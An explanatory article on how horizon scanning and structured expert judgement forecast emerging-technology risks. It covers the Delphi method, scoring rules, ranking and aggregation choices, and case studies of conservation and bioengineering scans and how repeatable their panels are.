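# How reliable are horizon scanning and structured expert judgement for forecasting the risks of emerging technology?

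## What are weak signals, horizon scanning and structured expert judgement?

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later, followed by sorting and rating the findings. Structured expert judgement, also called expert elicitation, is any fixed, documented procedure for getting estimates from experts and combining them. Governments, researchers and companies use these methods when they must prepare for a technology or hazard before anyone has much data on it. Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues mention national scans in Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark in *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*, along with a standing programme in Singapore that uses partly automated software to collect and classify material.

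### Weak signals

Horizon scans look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of developments that may later matter. The idea goes back to Igor Ansoff, a scholar of corporate strategy who wrote after the 1970s oil crisis. A small group of oil-producing countries had cut production to exert political pressure, and a global recession followed. Even experts who had foreseen higher oil prices did not foresee the embargo (van Veen and Ortt, 2021, *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*).

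Ansoff (1975) noted in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis already had modern forecasting and planning systems. The lack of such systems, which commentators had blamed for earlier corporate surprises, was therefore no longer an adequate explanation. He saw a trade-off: a firm that waits until its information is good enough for ordinary planning will meet more and more crises unprepared, but one that acts on vague information has too little detail to plan thoroughly. He proposed that firms match their response to what they know, by watching first, then taking cheap steps that keep options open, and committing large sums only as the signal grows stronger.

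Kuusi and Hiltunen (2007), in *The Signification Process of the Future Sign*, compare a strengthening signal to a meteor approaching Earth. At first the meteor is a small spot of light that few people notice, and it looks bigger and clearer as it gets closer. Waiting therefore gives people better information, but a problem they could have controlled early on may get beyond their control if nobody acts in time.

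The concept of a weak signal originally lacked an accurate definition, as Holopainen and Toivonen note in *Weak signals*, and later writers defined it in dozens of ways. When van Veen and Ortt reviewed 152 papers, they found a specific description of weak signals in only 68, and the most popular description occurred just five times. They broke the descriptions into keywords, grouped the keywords statistically and arrived at a definition in which weakness means distance from the perceiver's frame of reference, or what that person already knows and believes. Their example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who saw a video of the iPhone's launch in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. He did not know about the new subscription model that would lead so many people to get one. A telephone executive working on those subscriptions would presumably have interpreted the same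 video differently. If this definition is right, choosing who scans is part of the method, because the same item can be a weak signal to one person and already familiar to another.

The iPhone example also has a weakness common in this literature, which is that everyone who tells it knows the outcome. Most product launches that executives see change very little, and a fair test of any method for spotting signals has to count those too.

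### The stages of a scan

A scan usually has five stages: scoping, gathering, sorting, rating and passing on the results. In scoping, the organisers settle the guiding question, the field and region it covers, how many years ahead to look, and who will use the answers. In gathering, people read papers and news, go to conferences and ask colleagues, or use software to search the internet. Both methods miss things. People tend to find what they already follow, and software needs keywords, so someone must already have some idea of what to look for.

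Amanatidou and colleagues worked on a European project, Scanning for Emerging Science and Technology Issues, that tried many of these tools side by side, including search engines, text-mining software, surveys, workshops and Twitter. The team also set up a wiki, hoping volunteers would describe new issues, but most contributors did not want to spend time writing full articles and sent web links instead.

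In the sorting stage, scanners discard irrelevant material, group what remains, and turn signals into issues. An issue is a possible development, written up from one or more signals, that a panel can score. For instance, a laboratory result on reading brain activity may mean little on its own, but together with a new funding programme and a company's prototype, it could support an issue about consumer devices that record people's mental states. Experts on the European project selected signals by asking how plausible the underlying issue was, how large its impact might be, whether policy already covered it, and how strongly the signal pointed to it.

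A panel then rates the issues and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The organisers send short write-ups of these to whoever asked for the scan, such as officials or funders. Deciding what to do about an issue is a further step, because it depends on an organisation's values and budget as well as on the evidence.

Amanatidou and colleagues distinguish exploratory scanning from issue-centred scanning. In exploratory scanning, analysts start without a particular issue in mind. They set a loose search profile for a field such as healthcare or energy, combining its keywords with words such as "breakthrough" or "crisis", and build issues from what they find. In issue-centred scanning, analysts start with a possible development that somebody has already described. They look for a document that sets out a full storyline, from present findings to a large future effect, and then search for further signals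 that support or contradict it. They may track those signals for years.

The difference between exploratory and issue-centred scanning resembles that between forming a hypothesis and testing one. Exploratory scanning can find things that nobody was looking for, but it also picks up a lot of noise. Issue-centred scanning is better at showing whether a known concern is growing or fading, but it misses developments that aren't already on someone's list.

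### Ranked lists and probabilities

A scan usually produces a ranked list of issues, which helps an organisation decide where to direct its attention. An elicitation starts with a question that someone has already framed and produces a numerical estimate, such as the probability that a certain event will happen by 2035 or a range that the expert is 90% sure will contain the true figure. The organisers then combine the experts' answers, either by weighting all experts equally or by giving more weight to those who did well on test questions. An organisation can use both methods, first scanning for issues and then asking experts for probabilities on the ones that matter most to it.

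### The Delphi method

Many scans and elicitations borrow from the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. RAND had studied ways to pool opinions since its early days. According to *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), the decisive addition was repeated rounds with controlled feedback, which Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced in 1953. They described their experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963).

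The argument for Delphi rested largely on the faults of committees. Dalkey (1967) wrote in *Delphi* that the person who talks most in an ordinary meeting tends to sway the group, and that influence over a group has no significant correlation with competence. He added that much of what people say is irrelevant and that social pressure pushes them towards compromise. Anonymity was meant to reduce the influence of the dominant talker. INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, a photograph from the RAND archives, shows participants sitting in separate cubicles. Controlled feedback, in which the organisers passed on only summaries, cut down irrelevant talk. The group's answer was a statistic, normally the median (the middle answer), so nobody had to compromise for the exercise to end, and opinions normally still differed in the last round.

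In a typical exercise, participants first filled in a questionnaire with numerical estimates, such as the date by which a technology would exist. The organisers reported the median and the interquartile range (the range containing the middle half of the answers) and invited participants to revise their estimates. Those whose answers were still far from the median gave their reasons, others replied with counter-arguments, and everyone estimated again.

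RAND tested the procedure mainly on almanac questions, whose answers the experimenters knew and the participants did not. In 1968 its researchers collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions from 14 groups of students. Dalkey reported that, more often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

It is less clear which part of the procedure helps. In an earlier experiment that Dalkey described in 1967, one group of 23 people received feedback between two rounds, while a control group of 11 answered the same twenty questions again without it. The control group's answers converged about as much and were just as accurate, so much of the benefit may come from reconsidering one's answers. Extra rounds did not always help either. In a small trial with ten graduate students, answers were more accurate in the second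 round than in the fourth, perhaps because the participants were tired. These results support anonymity and at least one chance to revise, though students guessing facts from an almanac are quite different from specialists judging the future of a technology.

### Agreement, accuracy and use

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that panel members' answers converged from round to round in most of RAND's exercises. For questions with checkable answers, the median tended to move towards the right one. For long-range forecasts, which nobody could yet check, Dalkey conceded that the researchers could report only the convergence. Whether a panel's members agree, whether they are right, and whether anyone acts on what they say are therefore separate questions.

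Agreement is the extent to which raters, or separate panels, give the same ratings. Dalkey called this reliability. He drew pairs of groups at random from his respondents, correlated their median answers to twenty questions, and found that larger groups matched more closely. A minister has good reason to want agreement, because advice that changes with the choice of panel is hard to rely on. But agreement does not show that the ratings are right. Experts who trained in the same places and read the same journals may share a mistake, and Dalkey pointed out that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

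Accuracy is how close ratings or forecasts come to what later happened, and only the passage of time can settle it.

The accuracy of a warning doesn't determine whether people act on it. They may leave an accurate warning unread or take expensive precautions in response to a mistaken one. In 1967, some fourteen years after the first Delphi experiment, Dalkey knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used the method to support a specific policy decision. Acting on a warning can also distort the record of its accuracy. Kuusi and Hiltunen give the example of a warning sign at a dangerous bend in a road. Drivers take care because of the sign, so the bend becomes less dangerous, and someone who later counted the accidents might conclude that the sign had never been necessary.

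### Scoring warnings and probabilities

The simplest way to check warnings is to sort them by what happened afterwards.

| | The development came about | The development did not come about |
|---|---|---|
| **The panel warned of it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The panel did not warn of it** | Miss | Correct silence |

Suppose a panel warns of 20 developments within ten years. Eight of them occur, and so do two important ones that the panel never mentioned. The panel has 8 hits, 12 false alarms and 2 misses. It anticipated 80% of these ten developments, but only 40% of its warnings came true. Both figures are needed, because a panel could avoid nearly every miss by listing hundreds of issues. Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because someone has to search for developments the panel didn't list.

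Probabilities allow a finer check because they can be compared with how often events happen. Calibration is how closely the two match. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of 50 events a 70% probability, about 35 of them should happen. Similarly, about nine in ten of the expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. If a tenth of the events on a list usually happen, a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every event a 10% probability, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for.

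The Brier score measures how close each probability came to the outcome. The score for one question is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. If an expert gives 10% to an event that then happens, the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. An expert who said 50% would score (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25. If the event had not happened, the first expert would have scored 0.01 and the second would still have scored 0.25.

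A single bad score proves little, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. If one of ten such events happens, an expert who said 10% every time scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, an average of 0.09. An expert who said 50% every time averages 0.25. The formula also gives experts a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

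Nobody can do this calculation for an ordinary ranked list. Ranking an issue third out of 15 does not give a value for *p*, and without a deadline, a development that has not yet happened never counts as a 0. Rank may also reflect several things at once. A panel may rank an issue highly because it would be serious, even though they think it unlikely, and in that case they were not wrong if it never appears. Issues are also often worded too broadly. For example, "wider use of drones in farming" could describe almost any future. Reviewers can judge years later whether an issue has grown, but that only compares one set of judgements with another.

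Before an issue can be scored, the organisers have to turn it into a question with a deadline and a clear test, and then ask the panel for a probability. For example, they might ask how likely it is that regulators in at least three countries will have licensed a certain product by the end of 2035. But a question narrow enough to settle may leave out the part of the issue that worried the panel.

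## How does a panel turn weak signals into a ranked list?

A panel of conservation scientists, practitioners and policymakers has run a horizon scan every year since 2009. The panel uses a modified Delphi method, in which members score issues privately in two rounds and meet between rounds to discuss them. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues report on the seventeenth scan in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*.

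### The annual conservation scan

Members spend several months gathering material, then each submits short summaries of two to five issues. For the 2026 scan, 26 members consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues. The organisers ruled out six about current shifts in funding and merged two pairs that overlapped, which left 88.

Every member then privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000, according to how novel each one was and how much it might affect the world's biodiversity in the next five to ten years. People get tired when they score that many items, so each member got the list in one of three orders, chosen at random. The organisers then converted each member's scores into ranks.

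The top-ranked issues form a shortlist about twice as long as the final list. In the 2026 scan, the shortlist had 35 issues. The organisers replaced two of the top-ranked issues, one because it raised ethical concerns and the other because an earlier scan had covered it. They also marked three as too well known because more than 55% of members had heard of them. Members could argue for keeping a well-known issue they thought important enough, and they kept one.

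Each member then cross-examines four or five shortlisted issues that someone else submitted, looking for evidence for and against them. According to Wintle and colleagues, the organisers usually assign each issue to people who don't specialise in its subject, hoping that they will have fewer preconceptions. Specialists can still add what they know at the workshop. By then, two or three people have checked each issue, including whether it is new or an old issue under another name.

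At the workshop, members discuss one issue at a time without being told who proposed it, and score it privately immediately afterwards. When they have covered the whole shortlist, the organisers convert the scores to ranks and reveal the 15 issues with the highest median ranks. Someone other than the proposer then redrafts each issue for publication.

One of the 15 issues for 2026 was the effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on land use. Studies had found that people who take these drugs eat less beef and processed food. Both take a lot of land to produce, so lower demand could slow the spread of pasture and cropland. The panel inferred this possible effect by linking findings from medicine, diet and farming, and nobody had yet documented any change in land use. Another issue was mirror life, cells built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Such cells might evade immune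 systems and existing drugs, but it is uncertain whether anyone could make them.

Two submissions turned out to be AI-generated. The panel examined them more closely than the others, and neither reached the final 15.

### The 2020 bioengineering scan

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, by Kemp, Adam and colleagues, used the IDEA protocol, in which experts investigate, discuss and estimate again in private before their answers are aggregated. Half of the 38 experts had taken part in a similar scan in 2017. The organisers asked for specific developments, such as an emerging change in the rules for genetically modified organisms, and discouraged broad topics. After merging duplicates, they had 83 issues.

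The experts scored each issue from 0 to 1,000 for suitability, which combined plausibility, novelty and impact. No expert could give two issues the same score, so each had to rank all the issues. They also answered yes or no to whether they had already heard of each issue. The organisers adjusted the scores for differences in how experts used the scale, then shortlisted the top 41 issues.

At least two "cynics" then researched each shortlisted issue. At the workshop, the panel discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed it stayed silent until at least three others had spoken, so that the cynics could introduce it in more neutral terms. Only 25 of the 38 experts attended, and the members from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among those absent.

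The main change from the 2017 method was the use of devil's advocates. The organisers secretly asked two experts to propose more speculative and transformative issues, and asked two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four (44%) reached the final list, compared with 20 of the 83 issues (24%) on the long list. Kemp and colleagues call this disproportionately successful, but nine issues are a small sample. If the organisers had drawn the final 20 at random, they would have picked four or more of those nine about one time in seven.

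The rankings changed a great deal between the two rounds. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that discussion had shifted people's views. Some of the change may have occurred because 13 of the original scorers were absent. A large change is also not evidence that the second ranking was better.

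The panel stopped at 20 issues because a clear gap separated the scores of the top and bottom halves of the shortlist. Scores within the top half were close together, so Kemp and colleagues published those issues without ranks to avoid a false sense of precision. They grouped the issues by whether they were likely to matter within five years, in five to ten years, or later.

### One score or several

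In both scans, experts gave each item a single score that covered several qualities. If the bioengineering experts had scored novelty, plausibility and impact separately, each would have given 249 scores in the first round instead of 83. Kemp and colleagues considered this but decided that it would bring little benefit for the extra work. They also decided against asking the experts how uncertain they were about each score, because experts judge their own uncertainty poorly.

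The drawback is that nobody can see how each expert weighed the criteria. Suppose two experts both give mirror life 600. One thinks it would be catastrophic but is far-fetched, while the other thinks it is quite likely but not new. Their matching scores hide this disagreement, and the organisers can't tell what evidence would change either expert's mind.

Separate scores make such disagreements visible, but the organisers then have to choose a formula for combining them. The choice can reverse the ranking, as in this invented example with scores from 0 to 10:

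| Issue | Novelty | Plausibility | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, serious threat | 1 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Unlikely catastrophe | 8 | 1 | 10 | 19 | 80 |
| New, moderate problem | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 150 |

The moderate problem ranks last if the organisers add the scores and first if they multiply them, because adding lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Multiplying penalises low scores more heavily, and a zero removes the issue altogether.

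Multiplying makes sense for probability and loss. A 10% chance of losing £1 million is an expected loss of £100,000, and halving the chance halves the expected loss. Multiplying by novelty makes less sense, because a well-known threat does no less damage. If organisers want a list of neglected issues, they can rate plausibility and impact first and then mark or remove the familiar issues, so that they at least see what they are leaving out.

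A novelty criterion can exclude an important issue whichever scoring formula a panel uses. Sutherland and colleagues describe record global cuts in science funding, including for conservation research, as part of the background to their scan, but none of their 15 issues covers the cuts, because these were already happening and widely discussed. Leaving them out is reasonable in a scan meant to find what conservationists have overlooked, but it means the scan does not list the 15 greatest threats to biodiversity.

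Novelty also depends on who is judging it. In the bioengineering scan, the median issue on the final list was already familiar to about 68% of the experts, so at least half the list would have failed the conservation panel's 55% test. The scoring did not select strongly for novelty. On average, 71% of the experts had heard of a shortlisted issue and 69% of one on the final list.

### Combining scores from different raters

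People use rating scales differently. Some give nearly everything a high score, while others use the whole range. Suppose rater X and rater Y score three issues from 0 to 1,000:

| | Issue A | Issue B | Issue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater X** | 900 | 850 | 800 |
| **Rater Y** | 100 | 500 | 900 |
| **Mean of raw scores** | 500 | 675 | 850 |
| **X, standardised** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Y, standardised** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
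| **Mean of standardised scores** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raters put the issues in exactly opposite orders, but the raw means follow Y's order, because Y's scores are spread over 800 points and X's over only 100. Kemp and colleagues dealt with this by using standardised scores, or z-scores. To calculate one, the organisers subtract the rater's average from the score and divide by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out that person's scores are:

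*z* = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Rater X's scores have a mean of 850 and a standard deviation of 50, so issue A gets (900 − 850)/50 = 1 from X. Rater Y's scores have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 400, so issue A gets (100 − 500)/400 = −1 from Y. Each rater now has equal influence, and the three issues tie.

Standardising also has a drawback. X may have given similar scores because all three issues seemed about equally serious. The formula treats X's slight preference among them as being as strong as Y's, and discards X's view that all three deserve a high score. This matters less with 83 issues than with three, because someone scoring a long and varied list has probably used more of the scale.

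The conservation scan's ranks also stop people who use the whole scale from dominating, but they discard the size of the gaps between scores. If someone scores four issues 990, 300, 290 and 280, their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first issue's large lead disappears. Z-scores preserve that lead, which helps if the rater has spotted something important but does harm if the rater is wrong or is pushing a favourite issue.

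Taking the median rank further protects the list against eccentric scores, but it can also hide a minority's warning. Suppose 10 of 26 members rank an issue first and the other 16 rank it 30th. Its median rank is 30, which puts it below an issue that everyone ranks 20th, even though its mean rank is about 19. Organisers who care about rare but serious risks could publish the spread of ranks as well as the median, so that readers can see when a sizeable minority is worried.

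### Likelihood-impact matrices

A likelihood-impact matrix is a grid with likelihood bands along one side and impact bands along the other. The panel places each risk in a cell, and the organisers often multiply the two band numbers to get a score. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to read, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

Imagine a matrix with five bands on each side. The likelihood bands are below 1%, 1–10%, 10–30%, 30–60% and above 60%. The impact bands are fewer than 10 deaths, 10–100, 100–1,000, 1,000–10,000 and more than 10,000. Here are four invented risks, with their expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of deaths if the event happens):

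| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Bands | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 100,000 | 1 × 5 | 5 | 500 |
| B | 0.5% | 10 million | 1 × 5 | 5 | 50,000 |
| C | 80% | 5 | 5 × 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 35% | 12 | 4 × 2 | 8 | 4.2 |

Risks A and B share a cell even though B would kill a hundred times as many people. This is called range compression, where a wide range of values ends up in one band. Risk C ties with both, although its expected deaths are far lower. Risk D, with about four expected deaths, gets the highest score.

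Range compression is a particular problem for emerging technology, where the worst risks may combine a small or unknown probability with enormous harm. The matrix would probably place mirror life in the same corner as risks A and B, and could not distinguish it from much smaller dangers there.

Organisers can reduce these errors by adding bands at the extremes and making each band cover a tenfold range. They should then add the band numbers instead of multiplying them, since each extra point stands for roughly ten times the risk. If the experts have given probabilities and estimates of harm, it is better to keep those figures, but often an expert can say only that something seems unlikely and would be very bad. A matrix can record that judgement, as long as nobody treats the product of two band numbers as a measurement.

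### Grading the evidence

A likelihood rating doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One expert may give an event a 50% chance because long records show that it happens about half the time, while another may choose 50% because they have no idea. The strength of the evidence also varies between issues on the 2026 conservation list. Fibre-optic drones have already left large amounts of plastic cable along the front line in Ukraine, whereas the concern about appetite-suppressing drugs depends on a chain of plausible steps.

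If experts give each signal only one rating, some will lower it when the evidence is thin and others won't. Lowering it also penalises the weak signals that a scan is meant to find.

In *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation*, Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues (2016) describe a scheme they developed for a partnership of British government bodies led by the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. The scheme treats evidence and likelihood separately. Scanners searched more than 600 online sources and recorded where and when each finding appeared, without at first judging its quality. For a report of H1N1 influenza in marine mammals, for example, they logged both an online news item and a peer-reviewed article.

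The team then judged whether facts or reasonable assumptions made each issue plausible, considering how accurate, authoritative and objective the sources were. When there was little published information, experts decided case by case. The team returned implausible issues to the database, where later scans could pick them up again if new evidence appeared.

A Delphi panel then scored the remaining issues for likelihood and impact. The panel discussed the scores and repeated the process until it reached some consensus on how important each issue was. It also recorded whether the effects were likely within three years, in three to ten years, or later. The partnership published separate lists of top issues for society, the environment and the economy, which showed differences that a single overall ranking would have hidden. In one quarter, for example, the failure of a "fat tax" appeared only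 on the social list and landfill mining only on the environmental list.

Testing plausibility first saves the panel time, but it risks discarding weak signals because there is little evidence for them. Garnett and colleagues acknowledge that relying on scientific evidence may exclude unlikely events with large effects. They recommend further checks with officials and other interested groups so that important issues with little evidence are kept.

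Seeking consensus carries a similar risk, because under this scheme an issue went back into the database if the experts could not agree on it. The bioengineering scan did not seek consensus, so an issue could reach its final list even if experts still disagreed about it.

Evidence grades also need to allow for how mature a technology is. In *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Mkwashi and colleagues propose a framework that divides devices into three groups by how close they are to the market. Scanners can do a rapid review of the evidence for devices nearly ready for sale, but for the earliest ones they have to rely on sources such as patents, preclinical research and conference papers. A panel that used one standard for all three groups would keep ranking the newest devices at the bottom of the list. The framework has not yet been formally validated.

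### What published scans leave out

Readers can judge these choices only if the people running a scan describe them. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, 2026) presents a prototype checklist of what a health scan should report. Eight specialists at the Innovation Observatory, Britain's national horizon scanning centre for health, adapted it from a checklist for scoping reviews, which are broad surveys of research on a topic. They tested it on 17 of the centre's own reports from 2017 to 2024.

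Some of the results appear below. The percentages leave out reports for which an item was not relevant.

| Item | Reports that included it |
|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 100% |
| Criteria for including a technology | 100% |
| Sources searched | 94% |
| Competing interests | 50% |
| How scanners selected signals | 46% |
| Limitations of the data | 46% |
| Full search strategy | 38% |
| Limitations of the scanning process | 38% |
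| Availability of data and other materials | 36% |
| Certainty of the evidence | 0% |
| Registration and protocol | 0% |

Nearly all of these reports included the centre's reasons for doing the scan and the sources it used. Most did not explain how the scanners had searched those sources or chosen among the results. If a technology is missing from such a report, readers can't tell whether the scanners overlooked it or rejected it.

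Some of the gaps are understandable. A scan of very early technologies may have no clinical results to grade for certainty, and client agreements may prevent a team from publishing its protocol, the plan it wrote before starting. But without seeing the protocol, outsiders can't check whether the team changed its criteria after seeing the candidates.

The percentages come from a small sample at a single centre, whose own staff scored the reports. These figures may not apply to health scans elsewhere, let alone to other fields. The Observatory plans to test the checklist with outside experts in a Delphi process.

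The checklist has 35 items, 28 of them mandatory, but none specifically covers a panel's rating scale, how it weights each criterion or how it combines its members' scores. A team could complete every item and still not tell readers enough to reconstruct its ranked list. Kemp and colleagues went further by publishing all their anonymised score sheets, so anyone can recalculate the bioengineering results with ranks or medians and see which issues would still make the list.

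## Do panels agree with themselves and with each other?

Organisers can check how much a ranked list depends on the choice of experts by measuring how closely the panel members' rankings match, or by giving the same task to a second panel.

### Agreement within a panel

The usual measure of agreement among several rankings is Kendall's W. It is 1 if every rater puts the issues in the same order, and 0 if every issue ends up with the same total of ranks. The formula is

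W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where *m* is the number of raters, *n* is the number of issues, and *S* is the sum of the squared deviations of the rank totals from their mean. Suppose three raters rank four issues:

| | Issue A | Issue B | Issue C | Issue D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Rater 2** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Rater 3** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |

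The mean total is 7.5, so the deviations are −3.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The sum of their squares, S, is 37, so W = (12 × 37) / (9 × 60) = 0.82. If the raters had agreed completely, S would have been 45 and W would have been 1.

In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues report a W of 0.150 for the first round of the 2017 bioengineering scan. They call this agreement "substantial" and highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁵). "Substantial" seems generous, since the p-value only rules out the possibility that members ranked at random, in which case W would have averaged about 0.05.

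Wintle and colleagues also compared each pair of members' rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median across 210 pairs was 0.112 and the highest was 0.463. Forty-eight pairs had statistically significant correlations, compared with about ten expected by chance. The members agreed somewhat, but one member's ranking was a poor guide to another's.

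Kemp and colleagues published their score sheets for the 2020 scan but gave no W in the article.

A low W is not necessarily a fault, because the organisers recruited people from industry, security, natural science and social science expecting them to notice different things. But W would also be low if members guessed about unfamiliar subjects, got tired, or weighed novelty and impact differently within their single score. Asking each member to rescore some issues a few weeks later could help separate these causes, because someone who can't reproduce their own ranking is adding noise rather than a distinct point of view.

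W can also be low when a panel agrees about nearly everything. In *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts*, W was 0.196, but all 117 items had a median rating of at least 4 and the ratings were close together. The panel thought all the items were important, so there was little difference between the items for members to agree on.

Finally, W can hide a split. If half a panel ranks four issues 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other half ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1, all the totals are equal and W is 0, even though each half is unanimous. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, recommend checking for such opposing camps and regard disagreement as a legitimate result, particularly in studies of the future. They ended their own survey of 110 experts on how COVID-19 would affect European football after eight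 weeks, although the experts had not reached consensus on every statement.

### Separate panels with the same task

Members can disagree a lot and still produce a fairly stable group ranking, because their individual quirks partly cancel out when the organisers average them. The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, gives the size of this effect. If *k* raters have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the average rankings of two such panels should have a correlation of about

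kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The 210 pairs in the 2017 scan imply 21 raters. With an *r* of about 0.11, the formula gives 2.31/3.2, or about 0.72, so a second panel of 21 similar people would probably have ranked the same issues in a recognisably similar order.

For *Research priorities for child and adolescent physical activity and sedentary behaviours* (2013), Gillis, Tomkinson and colleagues randomly divided 24 experts into two panels of 12. Neither panel knew about the other until the last round. Each panel proposed research priorities, rated them and kept a top 20. Members of each panel then ranked both lists.

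The average correlation between members was only 0.20 in one panel and 0.13 in the other. But the two panels' combined rankings had a correlation of 0.79 on one list and 0.52 on the other, roughly what the formula predicts. The 0.52 figure is quite uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.31.

The panels agreed less about which issues belonged on the list. Only 11 issues appeared in both top 20s, although the experts came from the same pool and answered the same question at the same time. Neither panel had to be very selective, since one chose its 20 from 26 issues and the other from 34.

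Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, randomly assigned 119 healthcare researchers and practitioners to four panels, two small and two large, and compared the panels' judgements. They asked each panel which of 11 features were important to the definition of "continuous quality improvement", a term for certain ways of improving healthcare. Members rated the features, saw a summary of their panel's ratings, discussed them anonymously online, and then rated the features again. A feature counted as important if more than two-thirds of a panel rated it above 3 out of 5.

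After the discussion, disagreement within panels fell in 36 of 43 comparisons. But the panels did not move closer to each other. Before the discussion, all four panels had reached the same verdict on seven features, judging four important and three not important. Afterwards they agreed on only five. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.36 in the final round.

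Part of the problem was the two-thirds cut-off. In one small panel, which had ten members left by the end, two features each fell one vote short of it. Luck also affects how repeatable a method looks. Two of the four panels gave the same final verdict on all 11 features, so the method would have looked perfectly repeatable if Khodyakov and colleagues had run only those two.

Panels can agree closely when the task is familiar. In *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests*, two panels of experts from different universities judged the difficulty of 267 questions for foreign-trained dentists seeking a licence in Sweden. The panels' ratings had a correlation of at least 0.70, and their pass marks differed by about one percentage point. Dental teachers have seen many students answer similar questions, whereas experts on an emerging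 technology have no comparable experience.

### Two bioengineering scans, three years apart

The bioengineering scans of 2017 and 2020 provide a rougher test of repeatability. They used nearly the same procedure, and each produced a list of 20 issues. None of the titles on the first list reappears on the second, but several issues are related:

| 2017 scan | 2020 scan | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
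| Vaccines and human therapeutics made in plants | Edible vaccines made in plants | Nearly the same |
| New makers disrupt pharmaceutical markets | Distributed drug development and manufacturing | Nearly the same |
| New approaches to synthetic gene drives | Agricultural gene drives | Same technology, narrower use |
| 3D printing of body parts and tissue engineering | Replacement organs from pigs | Same goal, different technology |
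| Artificial photosynthesis and carbon capture for biofuels | Enhancing carbon sequestration | Overlapping research |
| Microbiome-based therapies | Microbiome engineering in agriculture | Same technology, different use |
| Research by defence agencies | Malicious use of advanced neurochemistry | Military use |

A strict reader might count two matching issues and a generous one seven, depending on how broadly each issue is worded. Kemp and colleagues found more continuity in the underlying themes, such as inequality and regulation, but almost any two scans of bioengineering would share themes this broad.

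Kemp and colleagues offer three main explanations for the differences: a wider definition of bioengineering, a different panel, and changes in research and the world. The wider definition explains little. When the journal's reviewers asked which issues depended on it, Kemp and colleagues named only two, the governance of cognitive enhancement and neuronal probes that could give people new senses. The 2017 panel had placed "brain–machine interfaces" in its top 20 before voting to replace it because it fell outside the scan's scope. The two panels' interests were therefore slightly more alike than their published lists.

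The change in panel members could explain much more. Half of the 2020 panel was new, and the newcomers came from a wider range of countries and included more social scientists. This might be why the later list includes philanthropy's influence on research and the regulation of DNA databases. Comparing the returning members' scores with the newcomers' would test this, but Kemp and colleagues do not report that comparison.

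Research had changed too. Kemp and colleagues say that all the work behind the neuronal probes issue was less than three years old, which makes it a good example of a new development. But it is also one of the two issues they attribute to the wider definition, so it can't count fully towards both explanations. Their other example is recent evidence on climate change, which may have made crops for changing climates and carbon sequestration seem more urgent, although climate change was already a well-known concern in 2017.

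The organisers also asked for novel issues, and an issue that had appeared in the 2017 scan was less novel by 2020. They therefore wanted some turnover between the two scans, so low overlap doesn't prove that the method is unreliable.

The list of explanations omits noise, which probably mattered. A rough calculation suggests that two panels of 21 people would have shared about 13 of their top 20 issues if they had scored the same 70 with as little agreement as the 2017 members showed. The overlap can be smaller when panels also propose their own issues, as in the experiment by Gillis and colleagues. Noise alone could therefore have replaced a third to a half of the bioengineering list. The actual turnover was greater, so the other explanations probably account for some of it, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

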